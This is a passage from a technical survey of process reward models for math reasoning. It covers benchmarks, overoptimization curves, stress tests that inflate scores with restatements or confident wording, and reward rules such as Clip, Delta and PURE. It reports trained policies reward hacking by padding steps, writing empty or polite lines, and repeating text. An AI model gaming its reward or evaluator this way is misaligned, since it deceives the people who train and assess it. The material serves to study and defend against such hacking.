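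Some PRMs accept nearly every step. One built by the RLHFlow project labeled 95.0% of the correct steps in PRMBench as correct but caught only 13.0% of the wrong ones. Training a policy on its scores would reward most of the policy's mistakes.

Song and colleagues also compared PRMBench scores with best-of-8 results for seven PRMs and found almost no relation, with a rank correlation of −0.05. Math-Shepherd, which scored lowest of the seven on PRMBench, picked slightly better solutions than the smaller Qwen PRM, which scored highest. The low correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all seven averaged between 72.7% and 75.1% in best-of-8, leaving hardly any difference to rank. But the comparison establishes that best-of-8 can't distinguish a PRM that catches planted errors from one that doesn't.

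### Over-optimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a scorer fails under optimization, using models that score whole responses to general requests. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 pairs of responses labeled by the gold model, then optimized a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

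The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast true quality improves at the start and $\beta$ how strongly the scorer's errors take over. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the reinforcement-learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The researchers fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to pools of up to 1,000 responses, and it still held at 60,000.

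Best-of-8 is a very mild form of optimization. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.2 for a pool of eight and 10 for a pool of 60,000. Suppose scorer A has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and scorer B has $\alpha = 1.25$ and $\beta = 0.3$:

| Pool size | True gain with scorer A | True gain with scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.84 | 1.27 |
| 60,000 | 2.16 | 0.95 |

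A developer who tested both scorers on pools of eight would choose B, which is already past its peak in pools of 1,000. These constants are invented, but they show why a developer who tests with little optimization can pick the wrong scorer for training.

In these experiments, a KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much like stopping the training run early, but it didn't improve the score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

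Their explanation of the decline is also useful for PRMs. If a scorer's output were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, then choosing higher scores would always improve true quality, though by less than the scores rise. Since true quality fell, the errors can't have been noise of this kind. Text that the scorer systematically overrates would produce such a decline, like the rare false step that came to dominate the policy in the example with different values of $\beta$.

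*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula for these curves also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of labeled comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Making use of one more unit of divergence therefore takes about 2.7 times as much data. These results concern scores for whole responses, and the constants could be quite different for a PRM.

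### EST-PRM: edits that leave correctness alone

EST-PRM directly tests whether a PRM responds to things it should ignore, by editing solutions without changing their correctness. Shihab and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems, then plant a mistake in the middle of half of them. Removing unusable cases left 4,687 solutions. They counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right.

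The team then made three kinds of edit. Take a solution that computes $a = 2 \cdot 3 = 6$, then $b = 5 - 1 = 4$, then $a + b = 10$:

- *Added restatements* insert lines such as "Let me restate: a is now defined."
- *Reordering* computes $b$ before $a$. A program tracks which steps use earlier results, so $a + b$ has to stay last.
- *Confident wording* puts "Clearly" or "By definition" in front of the steps.

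If $S(x)$ is the PRM's score for solution $x$, $Y$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the edited solution, the *correlation collapse* is

$$\Delta\rho = \rho\big(S(x), Y\big) - \rho\big(S(\mathcal{A}(x)), Y\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across all the solutions. The *score-inflation rate* is the share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10%, so that $S(\mathcal{A}(x)) > 1.1\,S(x)$. The two can come apart. If an edit adds the same amount to every score, many scores inflate but the correlation stays the same. If it shuffles scores among solutions, the correlation can collapse without any average rise.

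When the solution's score is the mean of its step scores, simple algebra gives the condition for restatements to pay. Let a solution have $k$ steps with mean score $\bar r$, and add $m$ restatements with mean score $\bar u$. The change in the mean is

$$\frac{k\bar r + m\bar u}{k+m} - \bar r = \frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u - \bar r)$$

which is positive exactly when the restatements score above the solution's existing average. In the five-step solution from earlier, five restatements at 0.9 raised a mean of 0.64 by half of 0.26, or 0.13. The derivation assumes that the original steps keep their scores. A real PRM reads everything written so far, so an inserted line can change the scores of the steps after it.

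The table shows each scorer's correlation with correctness before editing, how much each edit lowers that correlation, and the inflation rates. The last row shows results for a general 8-billion-parameter Llama model prompted to judge the whole solution.

| Scorer | Correlation before edits | Lost: restatements | Lost: reordering | Lost: confident wording | Inflated: restatements (%) | Inflated: reordering (%) | Inflated: confident wording (%) |
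|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 | 22.4 | 32.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 47.6 | 21.5 | 13.9 |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Skywork PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 | 11.8 | 30.2 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 38.8 | 15.1 | 8.1 |
| Prompted Llama judge | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 | – | – | – |

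Reordering reduced Math-Shepherd's correlation with correctness by 40%. Adding restatements inflated nearly half of the Qwen PRM's scores, which is consistent with its chance-level result on redundant steps in PRMBench. Confident wording barely changed any of the correlations. Inserting random neutral filler lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012, so unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain the larger drops.

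Shihab and colleagues explain the reordering result as noise. If an edit adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma_\eta$ that is unrelated to correctness or to the original score, and the original scores have standard deviation $\sigma_S$, the correlation shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_\eta^2}}$$

Noise would have to vary 1.3 times as much as the scores to take Math-Shepherd from 0.381 to 0.229, and the paper's plot of the scores doesn't fit this explanation. After reordering, the scores of wrong solutions drift upward while those of correct ones hardly move, so the change is related to correctness. That would be worse for training than noise, because noise tends to average out over many samples and a bias towards wrong solutions doesn't.

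### How much weight EST-PRM's numbers can bear

The correlations were low to begin with. Even the highest, 0.434, means the score accounts for only about 19% of the variation in correctness. Part of the reason may be that the study averages the step scores for every PRM. If one false step in a ten-step solution lowers that step's score from 0.9 to 0.1, the mean falls by only 0.08. The minimum would fall much further, and adding restatements couldn't raise it. The results therefore apply to each PRM combined with averaging, and a developer who combines step scores differently can't assume they carry over.

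A low baseline also makes a PRM look robust, and a scorer that ignored correctness entirely would get a perfect result. The RLHFlow PRM shows no notable loss under any edit, but its baseline correlation was only 0.100, so it had little room to fall.

The edits were meant to be harmless, but three annotators checked 500 edited solutions and judged 11.3% of the reorderings invalid, compared with 3.6% of the added restatements and 1.1% of the confident rewordings. The team removed the invalid cases it found. But if 11.3% of all 5,000 reorderings were invalid, about 565 should have been removed, and the team removed only 313 solutions for any reason. Some invalid solutions probably stayed in, and a PRM that gave them lower scores was correct. This could explain part of the lost correlation, but it poorly explains why some scores rose.

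An inflated score isn't always harmful. If restatements lift a correct solution from 0.7 to 0.8, the policy may learn to pad its work, which wastes computing time but leaves the mathematics sound. Inflation does harm when it lifts a wrong solution above a right one, and the inflation rates don't separate right solutions from wrong ones. A score counts as inflated only if it rises by at least 10%, which is impossible for scores above 0.91 because the maximum is 1. The rates must therefore come from solutions that the PRM scored lower.

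The study's main limitation is that it did not train a policy. The restatements come from a short list of templates that a policy might never write, and a policy might find something much more effective. EST-PRM shows that the scores respond to changes that shouldn't affect them, but it can't show how far a policy would exploit this during training.

### Three simple defenses

Shihab and colleagues tried to detect the edited solutions with three methods, all on Math-Shepherd:

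| Defense | Restatements detected (%) | Reorderings detected (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lower of the PRM's score and a language-model judge's | 19 | 34 | 5–6 |
| Compare the score with those of 1,000 ordinary solutions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Subtract 0.02 from the score for each step | 13 | 22 | 4–5 |

Adding a judge worked best but still missed most of the edits. This method flags an edited solution if the lower of the PRM's and the judge's scores is more than 10% above the PRM's score for the original. The length penalty uses a similar comparison, which helps explain why it caught fewer restatements than reorderings. Each added line lowers the penalized score, so a padded solution is less likely to be flagged. The penalty might still discourage padding as part of a reward. Both methods also need the unedited solution for comparison, and in training there isn't one, because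 the policy writes the padded version from the start.

Comparing an edited solution's score with those of ordinary solutions doesn't require the unedited original. Shihab and colleagues say this check fails because the edited solutions' scores stay within the normal range. A simpler problem is that their rule rejects a solution only when its score is unusually low, so it couldn't catch inflated scores even if they rose above that range.

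### Searching for edits that make a solution wrong

A follow-up, *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026), addresses harmless inflation. It starts from a correct solution and counts an edit only if it both makes the final answer wrong and raises the score. The size of the rise is the edit's *exploit gain*. For any such edit, training would push the policy from a right solution towards a wrong one.

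An ordinary search for the largest gain tends to return many versions of one trick. Quality-diversity search keeps the best example of each of many kinds instead. The archive here is a grid of 25 cells, formed by five families of edit at five sizes. An edit can:

- add a confident but unjustified conclusion
- add plausible checking steps around a wrong answer
- wrap the wrong answer in formal mathematical language
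- quietly change the final number to a nearby one
- repeat the wrong answer several times.

For each solution, the search starts with one edit from every family. In each of 40 rounds, it then picks a stored edit at random, changes its family or moves its size up or down a level, and applies the new edit to the original solution. If the answer is now wrong, the PRM scores the result, and the new edit replaces the one stored in its cell if the new edit's gain is larger.

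When each solution was scored by the mean of its step scores, the search found 44 exploits against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, affecting 18 of 107 solutions to grade-school problems. The largest gain was 0.294, but only four of the solutions had a gain above 0.1. When the minimum was used instead, the search found one exploit. On harder problems from MATH, using the minimum instead of the mean reduced the number of exploits from 41 to 19 and the largest gain from 0.232 to 0.020. Counts alone can be very misleading, since the search found 645 exploits against an RLHFlow PRM, in every cell of the grid, but none gained more than 0.005.

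Shihab and Afrin distinguish three meanings of coverage. A cell can count as covered because the search tried something there, because the search found an exploit there, or because someone has proved an upper limit on the gain after repairing the PRM. Only a proven limit supports a guarantee of safety, because a search can miss an exploit that exists.

Proving tight limits for most cells can still leave a large gain possible in the rest. Suppose a developer proves that no edit can gain more than 0.02 in 24 of the 25 cells, or more than 0.29 in the last one. Then at most 4% of cells exceed 0.02, and the average of the cells' worst gains is at most 0.031, but the worst gain overall could still be 0.29. Random sampling would pick the last cell one time in 25, but training favors whatever scores highest, so it could exploit that cell more often. In a simulated grid of 576 cells, scaled so that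 the worst gain was 1, repairing 96% of the cells left a worst gain of 0.62, and repairing all but one left 0.15.

A limit on the worst case needs a measure of distance between edits. If the repaired PRM allows a gain of at most $\varepsilon$ on every tested edit, no possible edit is further than $r$ from a tested one, and the gain changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

$$\text{worst gain} \le \varepsilon + L r$$

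For the Qwen PRM, Shihab and Afrin used $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $L = 0.46$ and $r = 1$ and got a limit of 0.48, which is more than the largest gain they had found. Testing all 25 cells reduces $r$ to zero and the limit to 0.02, but only because their measure treats every edit in a cell as identical. Two edits to ordinary-language text can be very different even if they have the same family and size. The true $L$ could also be larger than the value they observed. They present these figures as diagnostics and don't claim a guarantee.

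The quality-diversity search itself added little at this scale. It found exploits in 40% of cells, while trying every cell in turn found them in 48% with the same number of attempts.

Repairing the PRM was more successful. The researchers searched 53 problems and found 20 exploits, fine-tuned the Qwen PRM to score those edited solutions lower, and searched again on 54 other problems. The repair reduced the number of these problems with an exploit from 8 to between 2 and 4, depending on the run, and the largest gain fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. The repaired PRM was also better at ranking correct solutions above corrupted ones. Training on randomly chosen exploits worked as well as training on those from the archive. But all 20 exploits added checking steps, so the experiment couldn't test whether training a PRM against one kind of edit protects it against another.

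## Padding solutions with extra steps, and reward rules that limit it

In the stress tests, researchers chose which edits to try, but a policy in training finds its own. When the reward is the sum of the step scores, the easiest edit is to write more steps, because any step that scores above zero raises the total, even if the step is bad.

A reward for the right answer removes the incentive to add extra steps only if it is very large. If a right answer earns 5 and every step earns its own score, six restatements scored at 0.9 each earn 5.4, which is more than the right answer earns.

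### One-word steps

Gao and colleagues used those same weights in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, an early test of adding step scores to an answer check. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, and tested it on MATH. They trained their PRM on hard Monte Carlo labels like Math-Shepherd's, using a larger model as the completer.

Rewarding only correct answers raised the policy's accuracy from 24.9% to 30.6%. Adding step scores to the reward lowered accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and it fell further later. The solutions grew longer while their steps shrank, eventually to single words and emoji.

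In one example, the policy has to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. Its first steps include "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98), "Establish formula" (0.96) and "Solve" (0.93), none of which contains any mathematics. Much later, it writes an emoji (0.20) and the word "nothing" (0.13). The whole solution has a return of 146.42, so it must have well over a hundred steps, since no step can score above 1. Part of the problem is that the PRM overrates the empty headings. But even the emoji, which the PRM correctly scores low, adds 0.20 to the return.

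Standard remedies for length did not stop padding from raising the return. Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution in three ways: with nonsense such as "Step done" at the end, with copies of a middle step, and with copies of the last sentence. With a penalty for each step, the first two kinds of padding still earned a higher return than the original solution. Enough copies of the last sentence also did so, whether the researchers used the penalty or divided each score by the number of steps.

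### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two rules that limit the total. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and cuts off anything above zero:

$$r^{\text{Clip}}_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

*Delta* subtracts the next step's score. In a solution of $K$ steps,

$$r^{\text{Delta}}_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1\\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1\\ 0 & \text{if } k = K\end{cases}$$

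The last step earns nothing from the PRM because the answer check already covers it. With a threshold of 0.9, the two rules treat the earlier five-step example, with its mistake in step 3, as follows:

| Step | PRM score | Clip: reward | Clip: return | Delta: reward | Delta: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −1.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | −1.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −1.3 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
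| 4 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Clip gives the solution a total reward of −1.3. Adding five restatements scored at 0.9 doesn't change the total, because each earns zero. Repairing step 3 raises it to −0.6. In the one-word solution, "Understand pattern" would still not lower the total at this threshold, but the emoji would lower it by 0.7.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, so the later scores cancel. From any step before the last onward, the rewards add up to that step's own score, and the total is 0.9 with or without the padding. Repairing step 3 doesn't change the total either, but it raises that step's return from 0.2 to 0.9, so training still favors the repair. The progress reward that Setlur and colleagues proposed also uses differences, but it subtracts the previous score, so it rewards a step for its improvement over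 the last one rather than for its level.

Under Delta, the policy can still gain by delaying the final line, because a restatement has a return of 0.9 from the PRM and a final line has none. Delta can therefore change which policy is best. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) develops alternatives that provably don't change it. In the example, applying Clip before Delta also removes this particular incentive, since a restatement scored at 0.9 then earns zero too.

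The table gives the MATH accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, first when it always chose the most likely next token and then when it sampled its answers:

| Reward | Most likely token (%) | Sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Right answers only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Answers and ORM score | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Answers and raw step scores, after one pass | 11.2 | 14.7 |
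| Answers and standardized step scores, after two passes | 29.7 | 27.1 |
| Answers and standardized step scores, after five passes | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| Answers and Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Answers and Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Standardizing the scores, as DeepSeekMath does, only delayed the decline. Clip and Delta prevented it, but with them the PRM added little to what the answer check achieved alone. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Adding the PRM with both rules changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points when the policy always chose the most likely token, and raised it by 0.4 to 1.8 points when the policy sampled. The gains with sampling are small but appear in all six models, which suggests that the bounded step scores carried some useful information.

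### PURE and the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues argue that adding up the scores is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Their method, PURE (Process Supervised Reinforcement Learning), values a step by the lowest score from that point on. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the return of step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

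Steps after the worst one get nothing because they no longer affect the minimum. Steps before it share its score, on the reasoning that they led the policy to write it. In a blog post on the method, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) say they didn't use the product of the scores, another common rule for best-of-N, because their PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong, which a product can't handle. Products also shrink towards zero in long solutions, so thirty steps at 0.9 would multiply to 0.04.

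PURE implements the minimum by reweighting the scores and leaves the usual summing code alone:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

Steps with lower scores get more weight, and as the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the worst step gets all the weight. At $T = 0.1$, the value Cheng and colleagues use, the five-step example has a total of 0.215, close to its lowest step score of 0.2. Adding five restatements raises the total to 0.218, while repairing step 3 raises it to 0.62. At $T = 1$, the rule behaves more like an average, and the same restatements raise the total from 0.57 to 0.71.

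Cheng and colleagues compare the two returns on a solution from one of their training runs. The solution's first three steps plan an approach, and the other six carry it out. They used $T = 1$ and left out the baseline for this comparison.

| Step | Part of solution | PRM score | Summed return | PURE return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Plan | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
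| 3 | Plan | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Working | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Working | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Working | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Working | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Working | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | Working | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The sum rewards every planning step and discourages every working step, including steps 4 and 6, which the PRM scored highly. A policy trained this way learns to plan and then stop. PURE discourages the whole solution, as an answer check would, but it discourages step 5, the first mistake, the most. It also penalizes sound steps such as step 4 for later mistakes, so it doesn't assign credit very precisely.

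For the main experiments, Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 57.5, slightly above the best PRM in that benchmark's original comparison. They then trained three policies on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems.

With the summed return, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25, even when a tenth of the problems also had an answer check. By step 80 its average score on five benchmarks was around 30, down from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, training on the PRM alone stayed stable for over 200 steps, but at about step 270 the PRM's reward shot up while the share of right answers fell sharply. Every run that relied on the PRM alone ended in this kind of reward hacking.

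Adding answers for a tenth of the problems kept the minimum form stable for the full 500 steps. The table gives the average accuracy on the five benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Answers to all problems | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| PRM only | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| PRM, plus answers to a tenth of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

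The 49.3 appears to be an arithmetic error. The five scores behind it average 48.3, so the PRM alone only matched the answer check on that model.

The 53.3 average also looks less impressive when broken down by benchmark. The combined reward beats the answer check by a total of 25 points across the five benchmarks, but 22.5 of those points come from a nine-problem difference on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. On the other four benchmarks, the combined reward averages 46.0 and the answer check 45.3. The improvement on Qwen2.5-7B is smaller but more convincing, because four of the five benchmarks each contribute 4 to 5 points.

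Cheng and colleagues also report each run's best checkpoint, out of those saved every 50 steps. This makes a run that later collapses look better than it was at the end, and picking the checkpoint requires knowing the right answers. A developer without the answers would see only the PRM's reward, which goes up when the hacking begins. In PURE's favor, the runs with a PRM reached a given accuracy on 500 MATH problems in about 30% of the steps that training with the answer check needed, a result that depends less on the choice of checkpoint.

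*Logs of PURE*, the team's training records, shows that the summed form also trained stably when all 8,000 problems had answers. It averaged 51.2, about the same as the minimum form's 50.9. The choice of rule therefore mattered most when few answers were available. Yet in Gao and colleagues' experiments, summing ruined training even though every problem had an answer. One possible reason is that their PRM's scores are never negative, so even nonsense adds to the total, whereas PURE's PRM can subtract from it.

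In the same records, the minimum form averaged 48.3 with answers to 80 problems, 53.3 with 800 and 50.9 with all 8,000. Adding answers is unlikely to make training worse, so differences of two or three points between single runs may be chance.

### Plans, single steps and empty answers

Cheng and colleagues sort the reward hacking they saw into three kinds, with different causes.

*Planning without solving* comes from the summed return. One policy, asked for the value of $1/\cos^2 10° + 1/\sin^2 20° + 1/\sin^2 40°$, which is 12, writes seven steps with headings about which identities to apply but never calculates anything. The minimum form of the return avoids this. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a similar habit in a video-editing agent, whose step rewards kept rising after update 30 while its success at the task declined. It kept calling tools to gather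 evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Phasing out the step rewards between updates 20 and 30 prevented the decline, and the agent scored 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 with outcome rewards alone.

*Writing everything as one step* comes from a badly chosen baseline. PURE's code splits solutions into steps at blank lines, and one version subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions once for every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total reward of 0.6. The opening of a ten-step solution then has an advantage of −0.4, while a single-step solution has +0.5. The policy learned to stop writing blank lines, so the PRM gave only one score for the entire text. In one such solution, the policy put the corners of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32 in the wrong places and calculated the median to the base as $\sqrt{545}$,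 about 23.3, instead of 30. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps. Rahman and colleagues found that policies split simple operations into many sub-steps under one reward rule and merged whole solutions into a single step under another.

*Writing nothing useful* is the most common kind of reward hacking when PURE trains on the PRM alone. The policy answers "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or leaves the answer empty. The PRM scores each step using only the text so far, so a harmless opening can get a high score even if nothing follows it. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the way scoring PRMs process text and suggest that generative PRMs might avoid it, but they didn't test this.

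The reward rule contributes too. Limiting the gain from extra steps can make it profitable to leave steps out, as the five-step example shows if the policy stops after its two good opening steps:

| Rule | All five steps | With five restatements | With step 3 repaired | First two steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.2 | 7.7 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Clip, threshold 0.9 | −1.3 | −1.3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
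| PURE, $T = 0.1$ | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Under Clip and PURE, stopping early earns more reward than repairing the mistake, and it's also much easier. Delta's total is the same in every column, so it doesn't favor finishing the solution either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a right answer earned an extra 5, which outweighs these differences. PURE without answers has no such bonus. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) showed how far reward and accuracy can diverge by training policies that earned PRM rewards above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of problems.

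Adding correct answers for a small share of problems may not prevent reward hacking. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a rerun of PURE's code with three random seeds and a different PRM, also trained on PRM800K's human labels. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the PRM alone collapsed within 50 steps, and the policy ended up writing empty or nearly empty answers, which earned a reward of about 0.65. The learning rate may explain part of the gap from PURE's 270 steps, because Cheng and colleagues halved it for runs on the PRM alone and the rerun didn't. But the runs that also used correct answers to a tenth of the problems ended in hacking on all three policies, and both teams used the same learning rate for those runs.

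The same paper trained another PRM without correctness labels. A general-purpose language model judged many solutions together, and the PRM learned to reproduce those judgments. This PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench is about 48, well below that of PURE's PRM, yet both mathematics models completed training on its scores with no sign of hacking. With Qwen2.5-7B, a milder form of hacking began at around step 100. Asked to solve $|2n-7| = 3$, the policy correctly split the problem into $2n-7=3$ and $2n-7=-3$, earned 0.99 and stopped there.

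To find out why the empty answers had disappeared, the researchers trained a third PRM on the labels this one had produced, using the usual method for human labels. Again the policy wrote no empty answers, but it put complete solutions into one long step. So the labels seem to matter more than the training method, at least for which flaw a policy finds first. A developer who compared these PRMs by F1 alone could easily choose the one that fails sooner.

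Another way to limit the damage is to give the PRM a smaller role. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it only to find the first mistake in solutions with wrong answers. A right answer earns 1, and a wrong solution earns a single bonus $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, at the end of its correct opening steps. If the five-step example ended in a wrong answer, steps 1 and 2 would share the credit for that bonus and the rest would get none, however many restatements followed. As long as $\alpha$ is below 1, an empty or unfinished answer is also worth less than a right one.

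The correct openings of wrong solutions seem worth preserving. Liu and colleagues found that 88% of 3,000 wrong solutions had at least one correct step before the first mistake. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the policy failed in all 32 attempts but found the answer at least once when it continued from one of those openings. They report better accuracy with their method than with answer checks alone or with earlier PRM methods. But the method needs a known answer for every training problem, so it can't replace the answer check.

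### Repetition that the answer check accepts

Padding can return even when the reward is bounded and takes final answers into account. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PURE and a partial answer check, but doubled the weight of the PRM's scores. Wrong solutions became long and repetitive first, without visible harm. At step 361, solutions that the check had marked correct also began to repeat themselves. Rewards and accuracy had collapsed by step 365, after five updates.

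Cheng and colleagues blame these repetitive "correct" solutions. The answer check evaluates only the final answer, so it rewards all the repetition before it. The PRM could in principle score the repetition low, but PRM800K has no examples of endless repetition labeled as bad, and each repeated line may be true. Under PURE, repeating a true line that scores well doesn't change the minimum step score, so the policy receives no penalty for it.

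One attempted fix gave no reward to right answers with highly repetitive text, detected by searching for long identical passages. This didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms. The evidence that repetition caused the collapse is largely the order of events in one run with an unusually heavy PRM reward, so repetition could also be a symptom. Still, the failed fix shows how quickly a policy can get around a rule aimed at one form of padding.

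Bounding the reward fixes the fault that ruined the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, because a hundred empty steps no longer earn more than a solution. But it does not make the scores more accurate. A false step that scores 0.95 still passes under Clip, Delta and the minimum, and so does a polite line with no mathematics in it. In PURE, the bound delayed hacking from step 25 to step 270, and preventing it for the rest of the run required known answers.

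## Rewarded solutions that are fluent, empty or off the problem

Even when extra steps no longer raise the reward, a policy can learn to produce other text that the PRM overrates. In training runs by Tiwari et al. and Rahman et al., policies received high or even perfect rewards for elaborate but incorrect mathematics, for a single polite sentence, and for solving a different problem than the one given.

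### Edits that should and shouldn't lower a score

Before training any policy, Tiwari and colleagues edited ProcessBench solutions in eight ways to see how the scores from two PRMs would change. Four of the edits reword a solution, lengthen it, shorten it, or change the order within a step, without changing the mathematics. The other four change the question or the reasoning. One swaps the question, so that a solution about Jeff's walk to work is paired with a question about the length of a red rope. Another changes the numbers in the question, so that Jeff's workplace is 8 miles away but the solution still uses 3. A third inserts a baseless assumption, such as that two numbers are both greater than 20, and the last deletes the question. GPT-4o made and checked the edits, and the researchers reviewed the cases where a score moved by more than 0.5.

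The Skywork PRM's scores are forecasts of success, so the researchers graded each solution by its last score. The Qwen PRM judges whether steps are correct, so they used its lowest score. The table gives the average change in that grade for the 7-billion-parameter version of each:

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
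| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Baseless assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question deleted | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The harmless edits barely change either PRM's scores. EST-PRM found that added restatements inflated nearly half of a Qwen PRM's scores, but it added whole new steps and averaged the step scores. The edits here lengthen existing steps, and the grade is the lowest step score, which extra steps can't raise.

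Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning. That description fits Skywork better than Qwen, whose score usually drops sharply when the numbers are wrong or an assumption has no basis. Solutions with a baseless assumption lost an average of 0.78 points from Qwen, but most lost about a full point while many others lost almost nothing. If every solution had lost either a full point or nothing, about one in five would have kept its score.

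The paper's figures for the swapped question are hard to reconcile. According to the text, Skywork's score typically drops by about 0.8 and Qwen's barely changes, but in the table Qwen's score drops more than Skywork's on average. On either reading, at least one of the PRMs often gives a high score to a good solution to the wrong problem. The researchers also found that some PRMs are much easier than others to fool with text optimized for that purpose.

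### Training on the PRM alone

Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, with the PRM's grade for the whole solution as the only reward.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the same line: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The paper's abstract puts the rewards above 0.9, but that is true only of the Qwen run.

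The two PRMs failed differently because their scores mean different things. The Qwen PRM scores steps on whether they contain errors, and that opening line doesn't contain any. Since the lowest score sets the reward, each further step can only lower it. Suppose the PRM accepts each step of a hard solution with a probability of 0.8. A full ten-step attempt then passes only 11% of the time, while the opening line passes nearly every time. PURE's policies learned to reply "Thank you" for the same reason.

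GRPO also makes this kind of collapse hard to recover from, because the policy learns nothing from a group of identical solutions. Only a penalty for drifting from the starting model would then pull the policy back.

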